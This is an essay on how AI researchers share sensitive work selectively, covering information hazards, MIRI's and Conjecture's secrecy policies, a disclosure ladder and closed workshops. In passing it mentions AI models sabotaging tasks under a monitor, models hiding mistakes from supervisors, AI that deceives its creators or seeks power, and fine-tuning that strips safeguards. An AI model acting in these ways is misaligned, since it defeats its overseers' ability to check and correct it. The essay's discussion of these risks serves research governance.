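# Selective dissemination of sensitive AI research to trusted parties

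## What lies between publishing AI research and keeping it secret?

Selective dissemination means that a researcher or organisation shares sensitive research with chosen recipients, called trusted parties, while the public gets less of it, gets it later, or gets nothing. In AI, trusted parties include colleagues at other safety organisations, workshop guests, rival developers, government institutes and outside evaluators.

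Machine learning researchers have traditionally shared their work openly. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, attribute this norm to the hopes that everyone should benefit from the research and that researchers should be able to build on each other's work. They also point out that the norm was never absolute. Most labs did not routinely release either a runnable system or enough code and data for others to reproduce the result easily, often for practical or commercial reasons. Safety became a prominent reason for withholding work in February 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released the model in stages over the following months.

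Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Respondents treated the parts of a project differently. About 84% thought authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% thought the same of the trained model. 59% wanted institutions to discuss the ethics of a paper before publishing it. The answers predate today's systems, and only 17% of the people contacted replied.

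### Dual use and information hazards

Dual-use research is research whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) applies the term to AI as a whole. Voice cloning, for example, helps translators and audio editors, but also scammers. Such research often has no harmless part that could be published on its own, which *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) calls the conflation problem. If the goal of the research is a system that converses convincingly, the same ability can be used to support people or manipulate them.

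*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information, and sorts such hazards into types. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can arise without specifics, because a capable reader can work out the details, and sometimes learning that a thing is possible is enough. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a dangerous fact that was already public. People in AI alignment often use "information hazard" more narrowly, for information that speeds up AI capabilities, whether or not anyone intends harm.

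An information hazard, as Bostrom defines it, is always a hazard to somebody. By his definition, a tip to the police is an information hazard to a fugitive. So when a company calls a result hazardous, it is fair to ask who would be harmed by its release, since the answer may be the company. Brundage and colleagues warned researchers early on not to use misuse as an excuse for secrecy when the real motive is competition.

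### Why some readers and not others

A result that could help both attackers and defenders can be given only to the defenders. Whether this works depends on what each side could do without it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether each side would have got the knowledge anyway and whether it has the skill to use it. They place the people who gain most from a publication in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

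Who benefits from shared research depends partly on what is shared. A deep insight is most useful to strong teams that nearly found it themselves. Code is more useful to weaker teams, since a strong team can rebuild it from the paper. Trained model weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) are useful to people who cannot afford the training. Researchers therefore have some control over who benefits, because they can choose which parts to share and with whom.

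Publication helps defenders only if a defence also exists. When someone finds a flaw in software, the vendor can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user. AI misuse often exploits something that has no fix. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting people's trust in a voice they know. They tentatively conclude that in a significant fraction of AI cases, publication harms security more than it helps. They do not judge openness overall, because they leave out other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and public oversight of labs.

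A common objection to restricting publication is that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. For example, two master's students replicated GPT-2 while OpenAI was still releasing it in stages. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set this objection aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. That seems right as a rule for a community, though it is less reassuring to a lab that holds back alone.

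### The choices in every arrangement

Ovadya and Whittlestone break a release into content (what is released), timing (when) and distribution (to whom). Two more choices matter for sensitive work: the terms that recipients accept, and whether the public learns that something was withheld.

Researchers can share only a conclusion, or they can also share the evidence, the method, or the code and data. Brundage and colleagues observe that the less a researcher shares, the more skill and computing power others need to recreate the result, which slows down honest users as well as malicious ones. Experts at a workshop on estimating AI risks, described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), wanted to share high-level insights broadly and keep detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. They also thought that the structure of a risk model was often more useful to others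 than its exact numbers, and less sensitive. If so, researchers can sometimes withhold the numbers without losing much that others would find useful.

A team can share its research with a few friends, a vetted list, or anyone who asks and passes a check. It can set a release date, review the decision every two months, or wait for an event, such as another group publishing the same technique. For the terms of sharing, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, recommends enforceable handling rules, tiers of access, and limits on use, so that recipients use what they learn only to reduce risk.

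The choice people most easily forget is whether to tell the public that research is being withheld. Brundage and colleagues want anyone who adopts a more closed practice to state the reasons publicly, so that others can judge them. Bostrom gives a reason for silence: an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable and put more effort into it. Both points are sound, and the right balance depends on how much the announcement reveals. Announcing that some test prompts are being withheld tells an adversary very little, while announcing the discovery of a cheap way to train stronger models gives away most of the secret.

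The common channels differ on all five choices, roughly as follows.

| Channel | What | To whom | When | Terms | Does the public know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private circulation | Often everything, including rough drafts | A few colleagues | At once | Personal trust, or a request not to forward | Usually not |
| Closed meeting | Conclusions and arguments, less often code | Invited guests | At once | Often the Chatham House Rule: guests may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who attended | Sometimes, from a summary |
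| Embargo | Often the full result | People who need time to prepare | Before everyone else | Silence until an agreed date | Yes, in the end |
| Managed access | Withheld methods, code or data | Applicants who pass a check | On request | An agreement about use | Yes, or nobody could apply |
| Redacted public version | The conclusion and part of the evidence | Everyone | On publication | None | Only if the authors mark the cuts |

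Teams can combine these. A draft may go round privately, appear later with cuts, and leave the missing parts open to applicants.

### The 2018 proposal for sharing regimes

Brundage and colleagues suggested turning such choices into a standing arrangement, which they called "sharing regimes that favor safety and security". A group of organisations would agree in advance to share certain results only with each other. To join, an organisation would have to show good information security and follow suitable ethical norms. It might also have to accept random inspections by other members or by an outside agency the members had agreed on.

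One proposal is to share sensitive AI research within a group of trusted organisations. Its example is research on offensive hacking, which members could use to find holes in their own software but which would help attackers if released widely. The group would be modelled on an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), through which firms in one industry exchange news of cyberattacks. The hope is to gain some of the benefit that open-source software gets from having many people look at it, while limiting how far the research spreads. If members examined a capability and found no harm in wider release, they would publish it.

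The authors offered limited sharing as a research question. They did not know what would show that an organisation was trustworthy, whether all AI results or only some should go through a limited-sharing stage, or whether informal notes should count as well as papers and code. They also did not know why competitors would take part, though one idea was to offer a shared computing cluster as a reward. They doubted that limits on the spread of code could fully succeed, since well-funded actors can turn to espionage, but they expected their measures as a whole to lower the risk from less capable attackers.

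### The 2026 disclosure ladder

The 2018 proposal concentrates on who may join, while the more recent *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) starts from the research record. It proposes a code of conduct for safety research, including a "disclosure ladder" for work that researchers cannot fully publish. To see how the ladder's levels work, suppose a team claims that its monitoring system catches an AI model trying to sabotage a task.

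At L0, the public level, the team releases its code, its evaluation pipeline, its overall results, a summary of what it remains unsure about, and as much of its data as the law allows, so anyone can rerun the tests.

L1 is public with redactions. The team publishes the same package but removes the parts that would help someone misuse the model, such as prompts that reliably provoke sabotage, and records why it removed them.

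At L2 (controlled access), vetted outsiders receive the sensitive parts under agreed terms. They might be replicators, who repeat the experiment, or red-teamers, who try to break the system. The public still cannot see the prompts but can learn whether independent people got the same result.

L3 is delayed release. The team announces that the prompts exist and explains why it is withholding them, then publishes them once the risk has fallen or a countermeasure is ready.

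The word "ladder" is slightly misleading, because L1 changes the content, L2 the recipients and L3 the timing, so a project could use all three at once. The ladder excludes private circulation that is never disclosed to outsiders, since Navaie wants a public log entry for every restriction. Each entry would name the kinds of material withheld, the level, the people who signed the decision, and a date or condition for reviewing it.

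The underlying distinction is between openness about evidence and openness about capability. Navaie draws an analogy with the drug industry. Companies do not publish how they synthesise a drug, but they publish trial protocols, side-effect data and statistical analysis plans, so outsiders can judge whether the drug is safe without being able to make it. Similarly, a developer could disclose how it tested a model, how often the model failed and which tests went badly, while keeping the weights and training recipe secret. On this view, commercial secrecy is a poor excuse for hiding safety evidence.

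The separation is cleaner for drugs than for AI. A prompt that makes a model misbehave is both the evidence of the misbehavior and a working attack. L2 matters so much because it lets somebody outside the team check evidence that cannot safely be made public. Such checking is rare at present. In a pilot, Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, third-party audit or external red-team study of its main claim. This evidence is thin, since it comes from ten papers and a single coder. The code itself is so far only a proposal. Navaie has tried its scoring rubric on eight papers, with good agreement between scorers, but this does not show whether the ladder would prevent harm.

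### A safety finding that also speeds up AI

Suppose a small non-profit discovers a training technique that makes models much less likely to hide their mistakes from their supervisors. The technique also makes models learn faster, so a developer could build a stronger model for the same money. The defenders are people who want to make AI systems more honest, and the rivals are companies competing to build the most capable ones. These groups overlap because the safety staff best placed to use the technique on powerful models work at those companies.

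In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, published six years after his paper on hazards, Bostrom judged openness about safety measures plausibly good. He was more worried about openness in source code and science, because it could tighten the race between developers. If the leading developer needs six extra months to make its system safe and its competitors are less than six months behind, it can't take that time without losing the lead. The trick is both a safety measure and the kind of science or code he worried about sharing.

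Full publication gives defenders all the details, so they can test the technique, find its faults and improve it while the public watches. It also gives every rival the faster learning, and it can't be undone. A decent argument for publishing anyway is that companies that adopt the technique for its speed will get the honesty too. But this holds only if the two effects can't be separated. If a rival can keep the faster learning without the honesty, publication will mostly have accelerated the AI race.

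Publishing a method without its code would barely help. It might slow down a hobbyist, but the rivals of concern here are well staffed and can rebuild the method from a description.

The team could instead publish the conclusion and test results but withhold the method. The public would learn that more honest models are possible, and might press developers to build them. Defenders would know what is possible but not how to achieve it. Rivals would learn that a solution exists and roughly where to look, which is Bostrom's idea hazard. The drug analogy also fails here, because the method is itself what is being tested, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment without it. Controlled access would partly solve this problem, since a few vetted researchers could replicate the result and confirm it publicly, but more people would then know the method.

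Sharing the finding with the safety teams of rival developers would put it where it could do the most good, but the terms are hard to set. "Use this only for safety" is a sensible rule for a list of software flaws, but it is unclear how recipients could follow it when a single change to training improves both honesty and speed. An embargo has a similar weakness. A software vendor uses the waiting time to write a fix, but here the team would have to give recipients something useful to do before the embargo ends, such as checking whether the honesty gains hold in larger models. Otherwise, the embargo does little more than delay rivals' access to the speed gains by a few months.

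If the team keeps its work secret, rivals learn nothing from it directly, but they have the money and the motive to find a faster training method on their own. If they are likely to do so within the year, secrecy delays them only briefly, and defenders go without the safety result for that year. The public also cannot debate the decision, because it does not know the team made one.

Sharing the research privately with a few trusted colleagues gives the public no more than secrecy would, and it reaches only a few defenders. But it lets the team find out whether anyone can separate the honesty from the speed, which most of the other options depend on. If so, the team may be able to publish a version that helps defenders and does little for rivals.

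## How do alignment organisations keep research private by default?

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that works on aligning AI with human interests, adopted a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, which MIRI expected to do mainly when it could name a specific benefit to safety. Most research groups instead publish a result unless someone gives a reason to withhold it.

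Axios reported in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* that MIRI was the first research organisation to stop publishing all its findings openly. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that the step was useful, if only because it would give the field data on what happens when an organisation does this.

The secrecy centred on a research programme that MIRI had started in 2017. Its leaders, including the founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and the executive director Nate Soares, wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network by adjusting it in small steps to reduce its errors. They hoped for a method that people could understand and steer from the start. They described their general aim as "deconfusion", meaning learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. MIRI disclosed that its researchers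 wrote much of their code in the programming language Haskell, but kept the technical details private. Most of MIRI's other research was also private by default.

MIRI did not name a person or committee to approve releases. Describing the closed retreats it had tried earlier, it joked that ideas would get out only after a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" and with everyone's support. A gentler account on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, was that work should be released without any bureaucracy if everyone on the project thought it should obviously be public. MIRI also made exceptions, agreeing with the researcher Evan Hubinger when he joined that his own work would stay public by default.

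### MIRI's reasons

MIRI worried that work meant to clarify alignment might also show other people how to build stronger AI. Soares gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound to show how large the error could be. It doesn't make computers faster, and an alignment insight of that kind would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat on its own, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Nobody can tell early on which of the two a new insight will resemble, because its consequences may take five or ten years to appear. MIRI therefore wanted to delay releases, possibly for a very long time.

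One problem with this argument is that it is hard to refute. If an idea counts as risky until someone shows that it is harmless, and nobody can show that for years, almost nothing can be released. The argument also depends on how close AI is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most kinds of thinking. MIRI admitted that if deep learning was already close to AGI, its ideas would have little time to influence how anyone built it. Its staff disagreed about the timing, so it chose a policy for the case where AGI was distant. By 2023 some of them thought AGI might need few or no further advances in algorithms. If they were right, leaks had been less dangerous than MIRI feared in 2018.

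MIRI also thought that outsiders would lose little. It saw its current research as similar to Michael Faraday's notebooks of observations on electricity and magnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists could skip the notebooks and wait for the equations. Even MIRI's finished work had few users. Working engineers, for example, had no use for logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproven mathematical statements.

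That may justify not spending months polishing papers, but it is a poor reason to keep rough notes private. One commenter suggested that MIRI post its notes online once it felt confident they were safe, since dedicated readers would work through them however rough they were. The people most likely to do so were the few outside researchers working on the same problems. MIRI acknowledged that the damage to those collaborations was a real drawback, and invited the people affected to get in touch or apply for a job.

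The most persuasive reason is that privacy helps researchers think. Several of them, including Soares, noticed that they avoided ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet checked. They found that they could brainstorm more freely in closed rooms and at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Under the new policy, researchers could discuss an idea with colleagues and didn't have to assess its danger until someone wanted to share it outside the organisation. A commenter familiar with biosecurity recognised the problem from that field, where people avoid discussing defences in public for fear of giving attackers ideas.

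Still, the evidence for this benefit consists of researchers' self-reports, and nobody compared what open and closed groups produced. One researcher whom MIRI funded, but who worked outside the policy, published nearly everything and dropped any line of inquiry that seemed likely to increase risk. This researcher seemed content with the self-restraint from which MIRI wanted to free its staff.

Finally, MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining research to outsiders takes time. It compared itself to startups whose founders work in secret to stay focused, though it treated focus as a minor consideration. Whether secrecy saves time overall depends on how much outsiders would have helped. MIRI conceded that the longer it held a result, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely they were to duplicate it. But withholding a result let MIRI decide later whether to share it with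 the public, with another closed safety group, or only with groups that had good security and a commitment to the common good.

### Recruits, donors and the wider field

MIRI expected the policy to have serious drawbacks. Attracting and assessing new researchers would be harder, visitors and outside scholars would give less feedback, and donors would have less work to judge. MIRI planned to make up for the loss of recruits through events such as a four-and-a-half-day workshop for computer scientists and a summer fellowship that had taken 30 people that year. It did not expect to reduce most of the other drawbacks.

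Many of the replies concerned people who had not yet entered the field. Someone who might join MIRI in five years would normally prepare by reading its work and arrive already thinking along the right lines. A doctoral student working on related problems accepted that the policy might be right but dreaded spending a dissertation rediscovering what MIRI already knew. Another commenter thought the policy was sensible for a group concerned only with its own research progress, but very bad for building a field. MIRI probably would not have disputed this, since it had said it was leaving field-building to others.

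Secrecy also made it hard for donors to judge an organisation's work. A reviewer who compared AI safety charities each year pointed out that an organisation might publish nothing because its work was dangerous, because it had produced nothing worth publishing, or because its staff enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets. Funding such a group on trust would reward charlatans, but refusing would push honest researchers to disclose dangerous work to get funding. The reviewer suggested that large donors read the private work and vouch for it to small donors, but knew of no such arrangement at MIRI.

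MIRI did not run short of money. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reports about $6.4 million in support that year, and the organisation felt secure enough to skip its usual winter fundraiser. More than four-fifths of the money came from two institutions, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so the figures are weak evidence of whether the general public would pay for research it cannot see.

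### What became of the secret research

In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main effort. He was unsure whether the team had done the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. The work was also too slow, given how soon AGI might arrive. MIRI said some staff were leaving, some were trying to rescue the research and others had turned to new experiments.

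MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans and writing up its views on AI risk, and in January 2024 it announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It explained in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI development. Outreach, which MIRI had earlier given up to concentrate on private research, became its main work. Later that year, a member of its communications team told the forum user Roko that MIRI still did some alignment research, but "much less than before".

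In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee said that, in their personal view, a research push in 2020 and 2021 was "absolutely the right bet" and resulted in "(essentially) nothing". This push may have been the last phase of the 2017 programme or an experiment that followed it.

The public record can't show whether secrecy was to blame for the failure. Outside critics might have found a flaw in the theory years earlier, if there was one, but an open team would also have failed if the problem was simply too hard. The failure doesn't prove that the findings were safe to publish either, because a project can fail at alignment and still discover a faster way to train models.

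The outcome counts slightly against MIRI's prediction that the policy would speed up its research significantly, because even with any speed the policy added, the programme was too slow for MIRI's leaders. Secrecy has also made the failure less useful to everyone else, since outsiders don't know which approaches MIRI tried or where they failed. The case provides little of the data Clark hoped for, because it covers only one programme at one organisation, with nothing to compare it to.

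A researcher who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that they had kept quiet about that time largely out of fear. They left before the 2018 announcement, so their account is evidence about the culture around MIRI more than about the policy. In a related argument between MIRI co-workers about secrecy, one guessed that many researchers said nothing because this was easier than tracking what they were allowed to say. Another replied that the secrecy was mandatory.

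Later arrangements were smaller and more personal. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Kwa, 2023) describes a small team that Soares loosely mentored, which began in September 2022 with Vivek Hebbar, Peter Barnett and Kwa. Soares said he had an information-sharing agreement with Hebbar, under which the team's duty of confidentiality was to Hebbar and his judgement. He added that he might not have made this clear to the others. Another participant in the discussion had heard that MIRI's confidentiality norms were close to paralysing for some people.

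### Conjecture's written rules

MIRI published its reasons for keeping research private but hardly any procedure. Conjecture, an alignment startup, published its internal rules in *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), partly so that others could hold it to them and partly so that organisations with similar rules could talk to each other more freely.

Conjecture's rules cover only information that could speed up progress towards AGI, not information that would merely embarrass the company. This includes the fact that Conjecture is using, or is interested in using, a training technique that someone else has already published, which is an example of what Bostrom called an attention hazard. The rules are meant to prevent accidental leaks, and Conjecture left protection against spies to other policies.

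Conjecture supported its caution with a calculation. If each of *n* people keeps a secret with probability *p*, and they leak independently, they all keep it with probability *pⁿ*. For 30 people, that is 74% if each is 99% reliable, 21% if each is 95% reliable, and 4% if each is 90% reliable. Real leaks are not independent, since colleagues share habits and grievances, but the formula shows why telling fewer people helps so much. Five people who are each 95% reliable would all keep the secret with a probability of 77%.

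Every project therefore gets one of three labels.

| Label | Who may know | What it takes to open it further |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals, inside or outside the company | Every member of the project and the coordinator agree to make it private |
| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture and one other safety organisation | Every member agrees, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approves making it public |
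| Public | Anyone | Already open, and Conjecture assumes that nobody can take it back |

Conjecture's staff apply the labels to whole projects or code repositories where they can, because one secret project is easier to keep track of than a hundred secret ideas. Each secret or private project has an access document that lists who knows about it and any facts that members have agreed to share more widely. Conjecture accepted that this list is a small security risk. A coordinator, who at the time was chief executive Connor Leahy, knows about every secret and private project. Ideally, other employees should not know how many secret projects there are.

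### One idea on its way to an outside collaborator

Suppose an engineer at Conjecture is working on a public project about how neural networks work internally, and notices that one result suggests a faster way to train them. The engineer tells the project lead or Leahy privately rather than posting it in the company chat, because written messages leave traces.

If they decide to start a separate project, they discuss what it covers, where the information already exists, who knows it and who should know it. They then write the access document and move any existing notes into a folder that only the people on the list can open. Anyone can ask for a new project to be secret, and Leahy has to justify refusing.

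A month later, at a conference, a researcher from another organisation describes a similar idea to the engineer. The engineer may listen and find out how far the researcher has got, but may not discuss the secret project, even if the two might never meet again. If the researcher asks directly what Conjecture is hiding, the engineer should admit to following a secrecy policy and explain why.

To bring the researcher in, the engineer first talks to the project lead and then tells all the current members, who can object. If someone objects, Leahy decides. If nobody does, Leahy can still veto the addition, but should do so only based on private information about the person. If the researcher is approved, their name goes on the list. If the researcher's organisation joins the project, its coordinator also gets access. The two organisations should also agree on at least one person they both trust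 to settle disputes about releasing the work.

Conjecture asked its employees and interns to sign nondisclosure agreements, and said it would dismiss anyone who leaked on purpose, including senior leaders. Leahy would judge whether a leak was deliberate, in full view of everyone who knew the secret, and a colleague would take over if Leahy was the suspect. The company would treat honest mistakes more leniently. These measures give it little power over outside collaborators. Between organisations, Conjecture relied mostly on the threat that a leaker's reputation would be "forever tarnished", which it thought was strong enough because the field is so small.

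Readers found some practical weaknesses. Every member must agree before a secret project can open up, so projects become harder to open as more people join. The coordinator who approves each new name can also unintentionally hold up work for months, and one reader wanted rules requiring quick answers. The company's advice on candour is awkward too. Staff should be open about the policy when asked, but the accompanying tips recommend that they usually avoid implying that there are any secrets.

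### Secrecy norms between individuals

Many alignment researchers work alone or move between groups, so some people have proposed norms for individuals. One writer argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that researchers should share nearly all ideas about AI, including research on how to interpret models, only with trusted alignment researchers. The writer reasoned that far more people and money go into building powerful AI than into making it safe, so a published idea will usually help the builders more. The writer would have researchers publish an idea only if it helps alignment more than capabilities, which they thought almost never happens. They also advised against drawing attention to ideas that are already public.

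The proposal's author admitted that no system existed for sharing ideas privately, so the advice amounted to keeping them to yourself. The author accepted that this would make alignment harder to solve but thought the alternative worse. The argument also assumes that alignment researchers need other people's ideas less than capabilities researchers do, on the grounds that they tend to be more rational. That seems doubtful for a small field with many unsolved problems. Even Conjecture, which had strict rules, called most ideas "brain food", meaning they are valuable only when shared.

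A more modest proposal on LessWrong is that you shouldn't pass on an idea someone shares with you if they consider it hazardous, even if you think they're plainly wrong. Researchers disagree widely about which ideas are dangerous, and nobody knows in advance who is right. If everyone leaked whatever they personally considered harmless, people with unusual but correct worries could never safely confide in anyone.

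Without an exception, the proposal would let any stranger forbid you to mention something as ordinary as birds by declaring it a hazard. It therefore lets you speak freely about anything you already knew or later discover for yourself. One commenter put the rule more exactly, saying that if you would not have known something before time *t* without being told, you must not repeat it before time *t*. For example, if you would have found it on your own in a week, you must keep it private for that week.

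The first objection came from a commenter who misread the norm and asked whether Bob could stop people discussing Alice's research by calling it hazardous. He could not, because only the person who told you something has a say in whether you share it. The commenter replied that the norm then added nothing to the ordinary rule about keeping secrets. The norm's author disagreed, arguing that people see a personal secret as belonging to whoever told them, but may feel entitled to judge for themselves whether a fact about AI is dangerous.

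A harder problem is that people can't reliably tell when they would have discovered something alone. A hint can steer your research towards the same result, and you may sincerely believe you got there independently. The author acknowledged this and claimed only that the norm makes people mostly safe to confide in.

Some people would rather not hear secrets at all. One LessWrong user advised a friend looking for alignment jobs to accept very few secrets, because someone who knows the wrong one can no longer explain the true reasons for their beliefs and may find speaking publicly too much effort. This matters most for independent researchers, who rely on open discussion.

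### Which policies are still in force in 2026?

It is unclear whether MIRI or Conjecture still applies its policy as written. In the discussion of the 2025 fundraiser, the MIRI employee said that the organisation had adopted closed-by-default research "years ago", but not whether it had stopped. In 2024 another employee wrote that "we were/are keeping our work secret on purpose", which is also ambiguous. Even if MIRI's policy still stands, it covers much less than it did, because MIRI now does much less alignment research.

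Conjecture's website has a version of its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) that is still dated July 2022 but was evidently revised after first publication. It keeps the three labels, the access documents and Leahy as coordinator. It replaces the first names of Leahy's successors with job titles and omits the names of possible outside reviewers. The revision doesn't show whether staff follow the policy today.

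Anthropic says it decides case by case whether to publish research, rather than keeping it secret by default. It treats no area of research as automatically safe to publish, weighs each release's benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI, and sends difficult cases to a formal review. It has published less about how that review works than Conjecture did about its own rules. The norms for individuals were only ever forum proposals, so each researcher has always decided whether to follow them.

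## What do closed workshops and the Chatham House Rule protect?

Researchers who are not ready to publish an idea may still discuss it at a closed workshop, and organisers often hold these meetings under the Chatham House Rule. Chatham House, a London think tank on international affairs, states that guests "are free to use the information received" but may reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation" of the speakers or anyone else who attended. Any group can adopt the Rule by agreeing to it in advance.

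The Rule dates from 1927, and Chatham House revised it in 1992 and 2002, according to the think tank's *Our history*. The wording used between those revisions was stricter, and also barred guests from disclosing that they had heard the information at that meeting, according to *The Chatham House Rule*, a page from the Estonian defence institute ICDS. Today a guest may write that someone at a particular workshop said it.

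The Chatham House Rule protects the identities of people at a workshop, but not the information they share. Suppose a researcher explains how a small set of training examples can strip the safeguards from a published AI model. Another guest may describe the method to colleagues, test it, or put it in a newspaper, but may not reveal who explained it, where that person works, or who else attended. The information itself can still help identify the speaker. If only three companies have enough chips to run an experiment, anyone who hears the result can narrow the speaker's employer down to those three.

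In 2025, the hedge fund founder Paul Tudor Jones publicly described what AI developers had said at a private technology conference, without naming them. The cryptocurrency news site Cryptonewz reported that the conference followed the Chatham House Rule, which allows this. In *Why AI Rings Every One of My Alarm Bells*, Jones (2025) wrote that four of the top AI developers there had agreed that AI has a 10% chance of killing half of humanity within 20 years. He also recalled a speaker predicting that the world would take the danger seriously only after an accident killed 50 to 100 million people.

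### Terms that protect the content

Organisers who want to keep the content private need different terms.

| Terms | May a guest repeat what was said? | May a guest name the speaker? | What a guest risks by breaking them |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the record | Yes | Yes | Nothing to break |
| Chatham House Rule | Yes | No | Lost trust and invitations |
| Off the record | Usually not, though people use the phrase loosely | No | Lost trust and invitations |
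| Nondisclosure agreement | Only to people the contract allows | Only as the contract allows | Dismissal or a lawsuit |
| Classified briefing | Only to people with clearance and a need to know | Only to the same people | Loss of clearance, or prosecution |

Chatham House holds most of its events on the record, and may take one off the record if the Rule isn't strict enough. The Rule has no legal force of its own. Political Dictionary's *Chatham House Rule* explains that it relies on trust, and that organisers can exclude anyone who breaks it from later meetings.

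Stricter terms have drawbacks at a research meeting. Guests who sign a nondisclosure agreement can't freely use what they learn in their own work, and may later struggle to show that they had a similar idea independently. A classified briefing generally excludes foreigners, so it doesn't work for a conversation between American and Chinese scientists. The Rule suits meetings where the organisers want ideas to spread and the main risk is embarrassment or trouble with an employer, but it is a poor choice for discussing a secret training method.

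### What four AI meetings made public

In February 2017 Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin chaired a two-day workshop in Oxford called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". It led to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the report that proposed sharing regimes. The 36 listed participants included staff from OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft, and experts on drones, cybersecurity and autonomous weapons. On the first day they heard talks on neglected risks, then split into groups to work through attack scenarios and possible defences. On the second day a smaller group voted on which defences looked useful and feasible, to decide the report's focus.

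The workshop ran under what Brundage and colleagues call "Chatham House rules", yet they printed the list of participants. Taken literally, the Rule forbids this, so the organisers presumably asked participants for permission first. The report keeps opinions anonymous. It says that participants were very sceptical about formal verification (mathematical proof that an AI system will behave as intended) and that some thought the concentration of power was the biggest threat from AI, a subject the report mostly left out. The group also explored the idea of a chip that would prevent anyone from copying a trained model off it without first deleting the original.

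A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, had held a much larger meeting at Asilomar in California. The Icelandic research institute IIIM, whose director attended, counted 150 participants, including Elon Musk and DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis. Participants met under a "FrieNDA", a pun on NDA (nondisclosure agreement), and the Future of Life Institute posted only the talks whose speakers approved. One talk that became public, by Nick Bostrom, dealt partly with openness in AI development.

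The meeting's main product was a set of 23 principles for beneficial AI. Before the conference, the organisers drafted the principles from published reports and revised them after surveying the attendees. At Asilomar, small groups reworked the principles, sometimes producing several competing versions of one, and attendees then took a final survey, according to the Future of Life Institute. You On AI Field Guide's *Asilomar AI Principles* reports that each principle needed 90% agreement to make the published list.

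The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together Chinese and Western scientists. Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao convened the first with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Later dialogues took place in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, and the fifth was in London in April 2026. Some guests work for competing companies. The chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research signed the Beijing statement, and a researcher from the American developer Anthropic signed those from Venice and Shanghai.

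Each dialogue ends with a public statement and the names of its signatories. In Beijing in March 2024, they called for "red lines" that would prohibit AI systems that copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The London signatories warned that groups with minimal technical skill would be able to carry out some state-level cyberattacks within a year (Tsinghua University, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, 2026). The organisers' accounts give the topics discussed but not who argued for what. This roughly reverses the Chatham House Rule, because the signatories' names are public while most of the conversation stays private.

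In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a closed day-and-a-half workshop on using AI to automate AI research. Participants came from government, universities, civil society and frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) presented the findings the following January. The report lists 14 authors and thanks six other participants by name, but does not name the company staff who supplied its anecdotes. It also describes a disagreement between participants who expected AI to automate most AI research quickly and others who thought progress would level off much earlier.

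### What people say in private

A paper about how a company uses AI in its own research might help competitors, so the company has little reason to write one. At the CSET workshop, an employee of a frontier company described using internal AI tools to create about a thousand reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks for training future models), far more than he could have made by himself. A successful machine-learning researcher said that on well-chosen tasks, AI models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Toner and colleagues concluded from such conversations that heavy use of AI inside these companies was real and not just marketing.

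Some participants with government experience also spoke well of companies' willingness to share information with agencies informally. Toner and colleagues warn that strict disclosure laws could make companies more cautious by giving their lawyers more say. That risk is a reason to draft such laws carefully, but a weak reason to have none. Toner and colleagues also complain that outsiders depend on patchy information that companies release voluntarily, and their participants generally wanted more transparency.

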